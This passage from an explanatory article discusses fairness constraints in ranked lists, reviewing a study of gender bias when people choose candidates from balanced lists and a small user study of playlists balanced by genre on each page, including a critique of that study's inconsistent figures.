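With equal numbers of men and women on the list, the researchers detected no bias in ten of the 14 professions, the exceptions being the last four in the table. Among the 100 people choosing obstetrician-gynaecologists, 16 picked four women, when one or two would be expected by chance. The preference for women as obstetrician-gynaecologists and nannies persisted at every gender ratio the researchers tried, and it came mainly from female participants. In some other professions, male and female participants leaned in opposite directions and their biases cancelled out.

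With 100 participants per list, the study could miss small preferences, because a shift of up to about four points in women's share of the choices could be chance. None of the four biases was statistically significant for the first choice alone, perhaps because people judge their favourite more carefully or because one choice per person is too little data.

Balanced lists also require enough candidates from each group. Peng and colleagues used invented candidates, so they could include four women in each list of plumbers, but an employer with real applicants usually can't. A rule that follows each group's share of the pool, like LinkedIn's, would leave most such lists almost entirely male. The experiment therefore supports a fixed minimum more than proportional representation, provided that enough qualified people apply.

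### Do users like balanced pages?

Ghosh and colleagues, whose 2026 paper applies block constraints to streams, had ten graduate students rate two playlists of 15 songs on a scale from 1 to 5. Both playlists mixed pop, electronic and country music over three pages. One balanced the genres on every page, and the other only across the whole list. The students then did the same for 15 YouTube videos about machine learning, divided into tutorials, projects and explainers. They didn't know which list was which, and the lists appeared in random order.

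| Content | Balanced on every page | Balanced overall only | Preferred balanced pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs | 4.22 | 3.00 | 89% |
| Videos | 4.33 | 3.00 | 89% |

These percentages can't come from ten people. They match nine people, eight of whom preferred the balanced pages, and the average scores also match nine ratings. The paper's summary describes the preference as unanimous, which contradicts the paper's table.

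If nine people had no preference, eight or more would choose the same list only about 4% of the time, so the result is probably not due to chance alone. But the same few students rated both kinds of content, so the second result adds little independent evidence.

The study measured users' taste for variety. It grouped items by genre or video type, not by who made them, and did not measure whether any musician or video maker gained listeners or viewers. A listener may enjoy pop and country on the same page without caring who performs them, and might react differently if the platform balanced pages by the performers' ethnicity, as in the paper's main example.
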